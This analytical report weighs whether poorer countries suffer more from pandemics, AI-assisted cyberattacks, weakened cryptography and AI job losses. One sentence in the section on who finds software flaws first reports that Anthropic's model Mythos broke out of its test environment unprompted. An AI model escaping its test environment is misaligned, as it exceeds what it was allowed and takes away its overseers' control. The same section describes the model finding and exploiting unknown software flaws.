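African countries reported few COVID-19 deaths. They undoubtedly missed many, but it is disputed whether the true toll was also low.

Records of COVID-19 deaths are very incomplete in much of Africa. For 2020 and 2021, Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death figures from only 6 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region. Where they could compare excess deaths with official COVID-19 deaths, the ratio ranged from about 1 in Tunisia to more than 20 in Algeria, with 2.6 in South Africa and 12 in Egypt. Levin and colleagues cite a study in Zambia that tested people after death. Of those who had shown symptoms and tested positive, only one in ten was registered nationally as a COVID-19 death.

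In the Indian state of Karnataka, official deaths implied a fatality rate about one twentieth of what Levin and colleagues would have predicted from people's ages. Undercounting probably explains the difference, since excess deaths there were well above the official toll. For India as a whole, Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.74 million excess deaths in two years, the most of any country, though the range runs from 3.3 to 6.5 million.

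In Sierra Leone, better counting found widespread infection but few excess deaths. Osman, Aimone and colleagues (2024), in *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone*, tested blood samples from 224 adults in the city of Bo in July 2021. By the strictest definition, 69% had caught the virus, when hardly anyone had been able to get a vaccine. The researchers also used a national survey of deaths, in which doctors determine the cause from interviews with the family. They estimated about 6,900 excess deaths among people aged 30 and over from 2020 to 2022, or roughly 6% of all deaths at those ages.

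The government had confirmed 125 deaths, missing perhaps 98% of the total, but the true toll was still far lower than in India, South Africa or Latin America. A young population cannot fully explain this, because the study looked at older adults separately and found a fairly modest increase in deaths among them too. Osman and colleagues think some unidentified factor made severe disease less common in parts of Africa.

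Their estimate is rough, ranging from 1,500 to 15,000. They compared weeks when the virus was peaking with the weeks in between, so they would have counted any COVID-19 deaths in the quieter weeks as normal. Extending the peaks by two weeks made little difference for people over 70 but raised the estimate somewhat for younger adults.

WHO's 2026 estimates still had no usable national death data from any low-income country, so the 4% share for that group comes from a statistical model that relies on countries with better records. That figure could easily be wrong, but only a very large error would change the comparison with rich countries. If low-income countries had twice as many deaths as estimated, their share would be nearly 8%, about the same as their share of the world's population.

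### Did preparedness scores predict who would do badly?

NTI's claim that the Global South is especially vulnerable relies partly on the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped create. The index, first published in October 2019, scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international rules and wider vulnerability to biological threats. Rich countries generally score higher. The COVID-19 pandemic, which began within months, was the index's first real test.

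The Global Health Security index seemed to fail as a predictor of COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1), as countries rated better prepared tended to have somewhat more deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the index also found that it performed poorly.

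There are two good reasons to discount those early results. The virus hit Europe and the Americas hard in 2020, before the worst waves reached most other regions. Countries with better health systems also record a larger share of their deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with higher preparedness scores had more complete records of infections and deaths, which would make them look worse than they were.

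Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at Britain and the larger countries of the European Union, where the records are better. Early in the pandemic, higher scores again went with more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). The link had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths, as the index's designers would have hoped. Vaccines had arrived by then, so the scores may partly reflect how well a country can deliver them. But the sample is small and made up mostly of rich countries, so it is weak evidence on whether a poorer country such as Nigeria would do worse than Germany.

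### Vaccines came after the virus

Regulators first authorised effective COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that manufacturers were making enough for every country's needs by late 2021. The pandemic was deadliest in 2021, when WHO estimates there were 10.4 million excess deaths, nearly half the total for all four years.

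Rich countries got most of the early Covid-19 vaccine doses. Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues blame this on unequal political power, and add that low estimates of the fatality rate in poorer countries hid how urgently they needed vaccines. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of people had received two doses by December 2021, and 42% had a year later. By April 2022, about 84% of the adults retested in Bo had already caught the virus.

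Such a delay can change which country loses more people. In the invented example, suppose B fully protects two thirds of its old people before the disease reaches them, while A gets no vaccine in time. B's losses fall from 1.23% of its population to 0.46%, slightly less than A's.

Access to vaccines also depends on where they are made. India makes vaccines on a huge scale and was meant to be the main early supplier to Covax, the international scheme for sharing doses. When cases surged in India in spring 2021, it largely stopped exports for months, and African countries, which import nearly all their vaccines, had to wait. India and the countries it supplies are all classed as developing, but only India could put its own people first, because it had the factories.

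### Recovery

Poorer countries did not take longer to recover life expectancy after the COVID-19 pandemic, although they are usually expected to. WHO estimates that between 2019 and 2021 life expectancy fell by about one year in low-income countries and by nearly two years in middle- and high-income countries. By 2023 it was a year above its 2019 level in low-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries had also recovered by then, but in high-income countries the number of years people could expect to live in good health was still almost a year below its 2019 level.

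Returning to the 2019 level is a weak test of recovery for countries that had been improving quickly, though. Life expectancy in low-income countries rose by nine years between 2000 and 2019. At that pace, it would have risen by almost two more years by 2023, so by this rough estimate the pandemic may still have left these countries about a year behind. The figures also rely on weak death records.

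Life expectancy misses much of what people mean by recovery. A child who missed a year of school may earn less for decades, and a government that borrowed to get through the pandemic has less to spend on clinics afterwards. WHO says many countries have heavy debts and too little public money for health. Foreign aid for health was an estimated 30 to 40% lower in 2025 than in 2023, and WHO warns that sudden cuts could interrupt basic services and reduce access to medicines and vaccines.

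Cuts like these could leave some low-income countries less able to cope with a pandemic now than they were in 2019. The global average score for the core capacities that international health rules require, such as detecting outbreaks, has nonetheless improved. But between 2019 and 2023 only 8% of low-income countries sent WHO any data on causes of death, compared with 91% of high-income ones. A cluster of unusual deaths could go unnoticed for longer in a country that does not record why people die.

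### AI strategies that leave out biosecurity

NTI checked whether governments in the Global South were preparing for AI-enabled biological threats. Of the 141 countries it looked at, 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. The African Union's draft AI policy and the guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, didn't cover it either. NTI did this work before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and more countries have probably adopted strategies since. The omission of biosecurity from an AI strategy is also fairly weak evidence of neglect, because a government may cover dangerous pathogens in its health or security laws instead.

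The briefing recommends that governments add the subject to their AI and biosecurity policies and press for risk assessments and regulation in the countries where companies develop the models. It also warns against rules that cover only the largest models, because the computing power used for training is an unreliable guide to biological risk and a small specialised model can be dangerous too. If that is right, developing countries that want protection from engineered outbreaks need to ask for safeguards on small specialised models as well as frontier ones.

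NTI's other recommendations are for domestic measures. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can refuse to send dangerous material to the wrong people, and investing in public health, which would be useful whether an outbreak was engineered or natural. NTI also wants the Global South to ensure that new rules do not hinder the use of AI for health care and pandemic preparedness.

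## Are poorer countries less able to withstand AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Poorer countries usually have fewer specialists and less money to deal with a cyberattack, so the same attack is likely to do them more harm. But the poorest countries run fewer of their services on computers, so attackers have less to disrupt. The countries in most danger are probably middle-income ones whose governments and banks have moved online faster than they have learned to defend themselves.

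### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers take software that security testers use to probe an organisation's defences, and run it with a cheap open AI model or with illegally resold access to a commercial one. This makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

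Organisations now have less time to repair a known weakness before attackers exploit it. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that AI would increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. According to the World Bank, AI can also cut the time needed to find an unknown flaw and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes.

This should be worse for countries where fewer organisations keep their software up to date. But the NCSC was reporting on organisations in Britain, and in *Cyber chief* (2026) it was also referring to Britain when it blamed "tech on the cheap" for old weaknesses. Its reports are not evidence that attacks have risen in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

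The evidence for developing countries consists mostly of individual cases. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack government agencies in Mexico. The World Bank reports that they stole 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, officials' login details and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Amazon's researchers found in early 2026 that hackers with off-the-shelf AI tools had broken through 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. These cases show that AI-assisted attacks reach developing countries, but not that they do more damage there than elsewhere.

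### Costa Rica's national emergency

People who argue that poorer countries are more vulnerable often cite a ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022. In such attacks, criminals encrypt the victim's data and demand payment to unlock it. A gang called Conti began with the finance ministry on 17 April. According to ASERO's *Costa Rica ransomware attack*, the outgoing government refused to pay $10 million, and further attacks followed on the labour ministry, the social security fund, the electricity service in the city of Cartago and other public bodies. On 31 May a second gang, Hive, launched attacks that severely disrupted the public health service. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia, reports that 27 public institutions were targeted.

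The government shut down the computer systems it used to collect taxes, control customs and serve people on benefits. For a time it could not process import duties digitally or keep track of its revenue and spending. Rodrigo Chaves, who became president in May, declared a national emergency. The World Bank book *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024) describes this as the first national emergency any government had declared because of a cyberattack.

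Recovery took about two months. The NZ Herald reported that the United States gave some technical help through its cybersecurity agency and offered a reward for the arrest of gang members. Vergara Cobos dates the end of the attack to 11 June, after 56 days. But Hive had struck only eleven days earlier, and on 17 June Associated Press' *Costa Rica, 'under assault' is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks* (2022) still described the country as reeling.

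It is hard to say how much Costa Rica's income contributed to this. It was an upper-middle-income country at the time, and the World Bank reclassified it as high-income in 2025. Conti had also attacked the health service of Ireland, a far richer country, in May 2021, and the service needed about four months to restore nearly all of its systems.

The attack also began seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Costa Rica's case shows what a criminal gang could do to a middle-income government without modern AI. If AI makes such attacks cheaper, more governments could face one, including some that were previously not worth attacking.

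### Did the attack cost 2.4% of GDP?

Wiaterek and colleagues repeat a widely quoted estimate that the attack cost Costa Rica 2.4% of its annual GDP. The number appears in Vergara Cobos's book, where a footnote attributes the underlying figures to Datta and Acton (2022), who wrote a teaching case about the attack for an information technology journal. The calculation is short:

$30 million a day × 56 days ≈ $1.7 billion

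The footnote rounds this to $1.6 billion, which is 2.4% of a GDP of about $67 billion.

The arithmetic is fine, but the daily figure looks doubtful. An economy of $67 billion produces about $183 million a day, so Costa Rica would have had to lose a sixth of its output every day for eight weeks, including weekends. Some businesses probably lost that much at first, particularly importers whose goods were stuck at customs. But a shipment that arrives three weeks late is not a total loss, and people tend to find ways around a broken system. The footnote doesn't break down the estimate, so readers can't tell whether it allows for this.

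In *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks*, the credit-rating agency Moody's still expected a government deficit close to its earlier forecast of 4.8% of GDP. This is only weak evidence against the 2.4% figure, because losing that much output might have reduced tax revenue by less than half a percent of GDP. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* mentions only "substantial losses".

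The true cost was probably well below 2.4% of GDP, though nobody seems to have measured it carefully. Even 2.4% would be less than half the 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues propose as the threshold for a severe AI risk, so the best-known cyberattack on a middle-income government would not have counted as a catastrophe on economic grounds.

### Five hundred teams and six countries

A computer security incident response team tries to contain the damage from an attack on a government or company and get systems running again. The UN envoy Gill's comparison of 500 such teams with six, reported by Global Issues, does not quite match its source, the *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries do host more than 500 teams, but six is the number of low-income countries with a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international association. The data come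 from the World Bank's *Digital First Responders* (2024), so they are at least two years old.

The nearly 90 high-income economies have an average of about six teams each in the forum. Roughly three quarters of low-income countries have none. If the remaining six countries have one each, low-income countries have about one team for every 110 million people, compared with one for every 3 million in high-income countries.

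Relative to the size of their economies, however, rich and poor countries have similar numbers of teams, roughly one for every $100 billion to $140 billion of yearly output. Many teams in rich countries work for a single bank, university or technology company, and poor countries have fewer such organisations to protect. But this measure understates the disadvantage of low-income countries, because even a very small economy needs someone who can respond when its tax system stops working.

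A team can also exist without joining the forum, or join without being much use. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* estimates that 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team. That would be about five countries, which is fairly close to the earlier estimate. The situation is improving in some places, and the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Sierra Leone, Bangladesh, Bhutan and the Kyrgyz Republic.

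### Staff, money, backups and insurance

Cybersecurity workers are scarce everywhere. Vergara Cobos cites an estimate of more than 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide in 2023. The shortage is worst in developing countries, small businesses and the civilian parts of government. A ministry in a poorer country can train an analyst and then lose them to a bank or an employer abroad.

Governments in the United States and Canada spend more than $30 per person on cybersecurity, while those of India and Mexico spend less than $1. Income alone may explain India's gap, since output per person is about thirty times higher in the United States. But Mexico's output per person is about a sixth of the American level, so it spends much less on security even relative to its income.

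Banks are a particular worry because so many other businesses depend on them. According to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. This probably exaggerates the difference, because it compares the riskiest developing economies with high-income countries in general.

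Good backups are the best protection against ransomware, since a victim with a recent copy of its data, stored out of the attacker's reach, can rebuild without paying. Insurance can cover some of the cost. There is little good evidence on how backups or insurance vary between rich and poor countries. Vergara Cobos points out that about 90% of empirical research on cybersecurity relies on a single database of breaches in the United States.

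Bank capital can partly replace insurance. The median bank in a sample of 1,415 from emerging and developing economies had capital equal to 18.2% of its risk-weighted assets in 2024, more than twice the basic international minimum of 8%. These banks could probably absorb a fairly large theft. But capital does not bring a payment system back online, and a long outage could do more damage than the theft.

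Poorer countries have been catching up in their commitments to cybersecurity, such as laws, technical bodies and training. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, scores countries on these commitments out of 100. High-income countries' average lead over developing countries fell from 36 points in 2020 to 26 in 2024, and low-income countries improved the most. But the index measures what governments have set up, and a country can pass a good law without having anyone to enforce it.

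### Fewer targets, but more depends on each one

The main objection to this argument is that attackers target countries with more money and computers. About 70% of publicly disclosed cyber incidents from 2014 to 2023 hit high-income countries, which have roughly a sixth of the world's people. These countries had about twelve times as many incidents per person as developing countries.

Some of this gap comes from underreporting. The World Bank's researchers found many of the incidents by searching news articles in 98 languages, and they think more than 40% of incidents go unreported. Private companies in developing countries often have no duty to disclose an attack. But unreported attacks would have to be extremely common to close a twelvefold gap, so people in rich countries almost certainly face more attacks.

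Vergara Cobos scored countries separately on exposure and protection. The exposure score combined 23 measures of a country's economy, politics and use of technology, and the protection score was the UN agency's index. Both scores were mostly high in high-income countries and low in low-income countries. Several middle-income countries had above-average exposure and below-average protection, which is the most dangerous combination. Disclosed incidents also grew fastest in upper-middle-income countries, at an average of 37% a year, compared with 22% in high-income and 17% in lower-middle-income countries.

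Low exposure is unlikely to last. In 2005 about 7% of people in developing countries used the internet, and by 2023 about 63% did. A country with few targets can also depend heavily on each one. Someone in Germany whose bank goes offline can usually pay with a card from another bank. In Kenya most mobile payments go through M-PESA, so a week without it would leave many people with only the cash they had on hand. A national identity system can create similar dependence if people need it to open a bank account, collect a pension and register a phone.

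The World Bank's *Beyond just IT* describes how attackers broke into Morocco's National Social Security Fund in 2025 and leaked the personal and financial details of nearly two million people. That is about one Moroccan in twenty, all exposed through a single agency. A catastrophe would more likely come from an attack that stopped a system from working than from a theft of data like this one. Albania, an upper-middle-income country, came closer to that in 2022, when an attack paralysed most of the government's online services, including tax payments and civil registries.

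Countries can also suffer when an attack hits their suppliers. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost customers of the companies it hit directly more than $7.3 billion, about four times the initial fall in those companies' profits. A government that runs its tax, health and identity systems on one foreign company's software exposes all of them to a single flaw. This may still be safer than running its own badly maintained servers, because a large supplier usually has better security staff than a small ministry.

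### Who gets to look for flaws first?

AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters a lot who gets it first. In 2026 Anthropic tested a model called Mythos, which, according to the World Bank, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Linux and in every major web browser it was tested on. Mythos also broke out of its test environment without a human prompting it to. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. When a developer gives a model like this only to organisations it trusts, they can find and repair their own flaws before attackers get something similar.

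Those organisations are unlikely to include many social security funds in low-income countries. But poorer countries benefit when others repair the software they use. Google's AI tool Big Sleep found flaws in SQLite, a database program included in virtually every major operating system. Once SQLite's developers fix such a flaw, a phone owner in Malawi can receive the same repair as one in California. Giving early access to the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software may protect poorer countries better than giving each government its own copy of the model.

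Security fixes from large software companies do less to protect old phones and computers that no longer receive updates. An update can even put people who do not install it at greater risk, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. These fixes also do not cover software that a government commissioned for itself. Google is unlikely to check a small country's customs system for flaws, so that country needs either access to a capable model or someone to run one on its behalf.

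Cost is another obstacle. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, argue that defensive AI tools are expensive to spread across Southeast Asia because public money is limited and governments use many different systems. They suggest that Western countries and AI companies share computing credits and adapt tools to local threats, such as the region's large online scam centres. Cheap open models should help defenders as well as attackers, but an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to repair every serious flaw without breaking anything else.

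In September 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Anthropic, Amazon and other companies published a letter calling for a "surge" in defence against AI-driven hacking. The World Economic Forum's *Tech giants call for collective cyber defence action, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) lists the letter's three principles, one of which is to give more defenders AI that is good at cybersecurity. None of the principles commits a company to helping any particular country.

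### The cost of replacing weakened encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations need to switch to different methods rather than correct faulty code. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government designed to resist future quantum computers.

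The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have limited who can see the findings and have not named the affected algorithms. Publishing the details would help attackers everywhere, but the secrecy means that governments without access must plan an expensive change without knowing which of their systems need it most.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to the new standards to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Few governments in developing countries could move that fast. A government would first have to find everywhere it uses the old methods, including in equipment whose supplier may have gone out of business.

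Much of the switch to post-quantum cryptography will cost poorer countries very little. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI companies in backing a faster move and offered to support organisations and governments. These companies run a large share of the world's phones, browsers and data centres. When they change their encryption, most people with a fairly recent phone will get the new version in an ordinary update.

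Physical equipment is more expensive. Bank cards, payment terminals and identity cards often have cryptography built into their chips, some of which cannot run the new methods. Nobody outside a small group yet knows whether they will need replacing. Replacing 50 million identity cards at $3 each would cost a country $150 million, more than three times as much per person as the Indian and Mexican governments spend on cybersecurity.

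Delay also exposes more data, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and keep it until they learn how to decrypt it. If the weaknesses affect encryption methods, a government that finishes replacing those methods in 2032 will have exposed five more years of tax and health records than one that finishes in 2027.

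## Would AI job losses hurt developing economies more?

The loss of existing jobs to AI would probably not hurt developing economies more than rich ones. Fewer people in developing countries do the office work that AI does well, and so far AI seems to have reduced hiring less there than in rich countries. The simple version of the vulnerability argument has less evidence behind it for job losses than for any of the other harms. A stronger version concerns the jobs that developing countries hoped to gain, in call centres and export factories, and who earns the money if machines do that work instead.

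### How researchers measure exposure

In research on jobs, "exposure" means how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Researchers usually split each occupation into tasks, score how well AI could do each one, and average the scores. They then count how many people in a country work in the high-scoring occupations.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, has one of the most detailed indexes. As Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) explain in *Disruption without Dividend?*, it covers nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, and its scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI models. Each occupation gets an average score and a measure of how much scores vary across its tasks.

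Suppose AI scores between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on every task a payroll clerk does. The average is high and the spread is small, so AI could take over most of the job. For a teacher's tasks, AI might score 0.8 on writing worksheets but 0.1 on keeping order in a classroom, so it is more likely to help the teacher than to replace them.

Poorer countries score lower on AI exposure mainly because of the work people do there. According to the World Bank, almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Most of these small businesses are in farming, shops and hospitality. According to research reviewed in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), informal workers, who have no registered job or employment protection, are also much less exposed than formal ones.

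Even these low scores are probably too high, because they come from an index built from Polish job descriptions. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that people in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer ones. An office manager in Accra, for example, may spend more of the day on tasks that AI cannot do than one in Warsaw.

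Exposure scores also leave out cost. An employer who pays a clerk $200 a month has less reason to buy software than one who pays $4,000, even if the software could do both jobs equally well.

### A threefold gap, or a much smaller one

The IMF's estimates from January 2024 are still widely quoted. The National's *AI to affect about one in four jobs globally, IMF says* (2024) gives them by country group. Business Today's *IMF Warns AI To Impact 40% Of Global Jobs* (2026) reports that the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was still using the same figure for advanced economies two years later. Newer estimates from the ILO and World Bank are lower.

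| Estimate | What it counts | Rich countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | Jobs exposed to AI | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| ILO, 2025 | Jobs exposed to generative AI | 34% | 20–25% | 11% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026 | Jobs exposed to generative AI | about 32% | – | about 15% |
| World Bank, 2026 | Jobs AI could automate | 14.2% | 4.5% (with low-income) | 4.5% (with middle-income) |
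| World Bank, 2026 | Jobs AI could make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% (with low-income) | 16.2% (with middle-income) |

The 18.7% figure comes from China Daily's *AI impacts on developing nations gauged* (2026). The last three rows are not independent evidence, because the World Bank's exposure data come from Gmyrek and colleagues, two of whom have worked for the Bank.

All the estimates rank the groups in the same order, but the size of the gap depends on what they count. The World Bank finds a threefold gap in jobs that AI could automate. The IMF separates exposed jobs by whether AI is likely to complement the worker. It finds a much smaller gap in the riskier group, where AI complements workers least, with 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 24% in emerging markets.

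AI's potential benefits are spread more evenly across countries than its risks, but workers need digital access to benefit. In Latin America, up to half of the jobs that generative AI could make more productive, about 17 million, lack that access, according to the World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*. By contrast, Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, even in low-income countries. These countries could therefore experience the disruption before much of the benefit.

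### Hiring since ChatGPT

Actual hiring has followed the same pattern so far. A study cited by the World Bank covered online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, advertisements for the jobs that AI could most easily replace fell in rich countries. The effect elsewhere was much smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that fewer people in developing countries were using AI. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The protection from low adoption may not last. Online job advertisements also miss most hiring in poor countries, where small businesses are more likely to hire through personal connections than to post a vacancy.

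The effects were larger than average in some places. In South Asia, monthly advertisements fell by about 20% for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. In China, the effects were largest for entry-level jobs and highly educated workers. These are small groups, but they include many of the people who would otherwise have joined the middle class. In Kenya, finance, computing and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019.

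### The jobs that never arrive

Countries such as South Korea grew rich partly by using low-paid workers to make goods for richer countries. They began with simple factory goods and moved on to more valuable ones as workers gained skills and companies gained capital. India and the Philippines did something similar with services, including software and telephone support. The stronger version of the argument, which builds on Abungu and colleagues' point about cheap labour, is that AI could close this route in three steps.

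1. AI and robots replace cheap labour in the call centres and factories that serve richer countries.
2. Countries that have not yet industrialised lose their usual way of earning foreign currency and moving people out of low-productivity work.
3. The money that used to pay overseas workers goes to the owners of the AI, the robots and the data centres, who are mostly in richer countries.

A garment worker in Bangladesh has almost no exposure to generative AI by the usual measures, which are based on the tasks workers do. She could still lose her job if a foreign buyer switched to an automated supplier, a risk these measures leave out.

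Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) made the best-known economic case for this worry in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. They argue that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from half a century of trade. New technology tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many of these countries sell. It also tends to create markets in which a few companies, usually in rich countries, take most of the profit.

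AI can make a country poorer even if no one loses their job, by lowering the price of its exports relative to its imports, which economists call its *terms of trade*. Suppose a Philippine company charges $12 for an hour of customer support, and the same service then becomes available from AI for $6. If the company halves its price to keep the contract, its staff may keep their jobs, but the country must sell twice as many hours to buy the same amount of imported medicine.

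In the IMF paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modelled the effects of robots on a rich country and a poorer one. They assumed that robots substitute closely for workers and that the rich country starts out more productive. Because wages are higher there, its companies gain more from robots, and investment moves there from the poorer country. If the robots replace only unskilled workers, the poorer country's terms of trade can worsen for good, leaving it with a permanently lower GDP. The result depends heavily on the assumption about substitution and could change if AI mostly helps unskilled workers do more.

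Factory work was already becoming a less reliable route to development before modern AI. Rodrik (2016), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, found that factory employment in many developing countries had peaked at much lower incomes than in countries that industrialised earlier, though Asian exporters were largely an exception. Gmyrek and colleagues see a similar danger for office work. In today's rich countries, clerical jobs gave many people, especially women, a way into better employment. Poorer countries might lose those jobs before they become common.

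But some developing countries could gain from the same changes. Better machine translation may let more people sell services abroad, and the World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37% by 2040. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, already export about a third of the goods used to build AI systems. For jobs linked to exports, the World Bank expects fairly small effects in Ethiopia and Viet Nam, and thinks employment is more likely to rise than fall in Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia.

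Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is plausible, but most of the support for it comes from economic models. The part about factory jobs depends on robots becoming much better and cheaper, which the World Bank treats as a less likely scenario for the next ten years. AI can already do much of the work in office services.

### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippines is a good test because its outsourcing industry sells the kind of work that AI does well. The industry's trade association counted about 1.8 million workers in 2024, a little under 4% of all Filipino workers, and $38 billion in revenue. It expected further growth in 2025. The World Bank puts the industry's employment lower, at about 1.3 million, but that number looks old.

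So employment was still growing two years after ChatGPT came out, which is evidence against an immediate collapse. But trade associations have an interest in sounding optimistic, and the figures are too early to reflect the effect of the AI systems that companies can now use to answer calls.

AI could shrink the workforce without replacing anyone completely. In one trial that the World Bank cites, an AI assistant helped customer-support staff handle 15% more work. If every agent in the Philippines became 15% more productive and the number of calls stayed the same, companies would need about 13% fewer people:

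1 − (1 ÷ 1.15) ≈ 13%

In an industry of 1.8 million jobs, that is about 235,000. But productivity gains also make outsourcing cheaper, so foreign companies might send more work. Some studies find that AI increases outsourcing to developing countries, some find no measurable effect, and others find a decrease.

The most worrying figure comes from online freelancing, where one large platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Freelance work is likely to be affected first, because a client can just stop posting jobs, while a bank with a call centre in Manila has to consider contracts, training and customer complaints. The fall could be an early sign of job losses in call centres, or it could be largely specific to tasks such as writing and translation.

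South Asian data also suggest that jobs connected to foreign companies are at greater risk. A World Bank analysis of about 196,000 firms found that generative AI had slowed hiring most at the local branches of multinationals and less at purely local firms. Multinationals can easily move work between countries, and they adopted AI sooner. But the data end in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

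### Who could afford to replace lost wages?

A government that wants to support people who lose their jobs needs money and a way to pay them. The cost for one year, as a share of tax revenue, is roughly:

(share of jobs lost × labour's share of GDP × share of wages replaced) ÷ (tax revenue as a share of GDP)

Germany collects about 38% of GDP in taxes and social security contributions, and the Philippines about 18%. To keep the comparison simple, assume that workers earn half of GDP in both countries, that those who lose their jobs earned the average wage, and that the government replaces half of their lost wages.

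| | Germany | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if 5% of jobs disappear | 3.3% of tax revenue | 6.9% of tax revenue |
| Cost if every job AI could automate disappears | 9.3% of tax revenue | 6.3% of tax revenue |

The second row uses the World Bank's automation figures for rich and developing countries. If Germany and the Philippines lose the same share of jobs, the burden is about twice as heavy in the Philippines. But if each loses the jobs that AI could automate, Germany's bill is larger even relative to its revenue, because its greater exposure outweighs its larger tax base.

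This result depends on wages. Jobs that AI could automate are often among the better-paid ones in a developing country. If these jobs paid more than about one and a half times the average wage in the Philippines but only the average wage in Germany, the Philippines would again bear the heavier burden. More than 4.5% of Philippine jobs may also be at risk, because the country has an unusually large outsourcing industry.

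Even with enough money, many governments would have no system for paying people who lose their jobs. Three out of four people in low-income countries would get no social protection benefits after losing a job. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a voluntary savings scheme that informal workers can use by mobile phone, took five years to reach 3 million savers. Togo could send emergency payments quickly in 2020 only because mobile money was already widespread there.

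Low-income countries spend 1.6% of GDP on all social protection, compared with 6.4% in upper-middle-income countries. Under the same assumptions, supporting 2% of workers for a year in a typical low-income country would cost 0.5% of GDP, or nearly a third of its social protection budget.

Families and informal work fill some of the gap. A laid-off call-centre worker in Manila may start driving a motorcycle taxi or helping in a relative's shop. This keeps the unemployment rate low, but it can hide a large fall in income. People who move into informal work also compete with those who were already poor. In many rich countries, unemployment benefits give people more time to look for a better job.

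Money sent home by relatives abroad also helps cushion families against job losses. These remittances equal about 8% of GDP in the Philippines, and many Filipinos overseas are nurses, carers or sailors, whose work AI is less likely to take over soon. But remittances do not help every country or family, and they would help less if AI caused unemployment where migrants work.

### Can a slow loss be a catastrophe?

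Most job losses would come too gradually to count as a severe risk under Ireri and colleagues' test. A country that fails to industrialise over thirty years may still lose far more than it would in a cyberattack, but if that were called a catastrophe, many ordinary failures of development would be catastrophes too.

A sudden collapse in outsourcing could meet the test, though. Philippine GDP is about $490 billion, so the 5% threshold is about $24 billion. To reach that on its own, the outsourcing industry would have to lose nearly two thirds of its 2024 revenue within a few months. That looks unlikely while clients have contracts and many customers still prefer to speak to a person. Fewer lost contracts would be enough if call-centre workers also cut their spending sharply, hurting shops and lowering property prices in the cities where they live.

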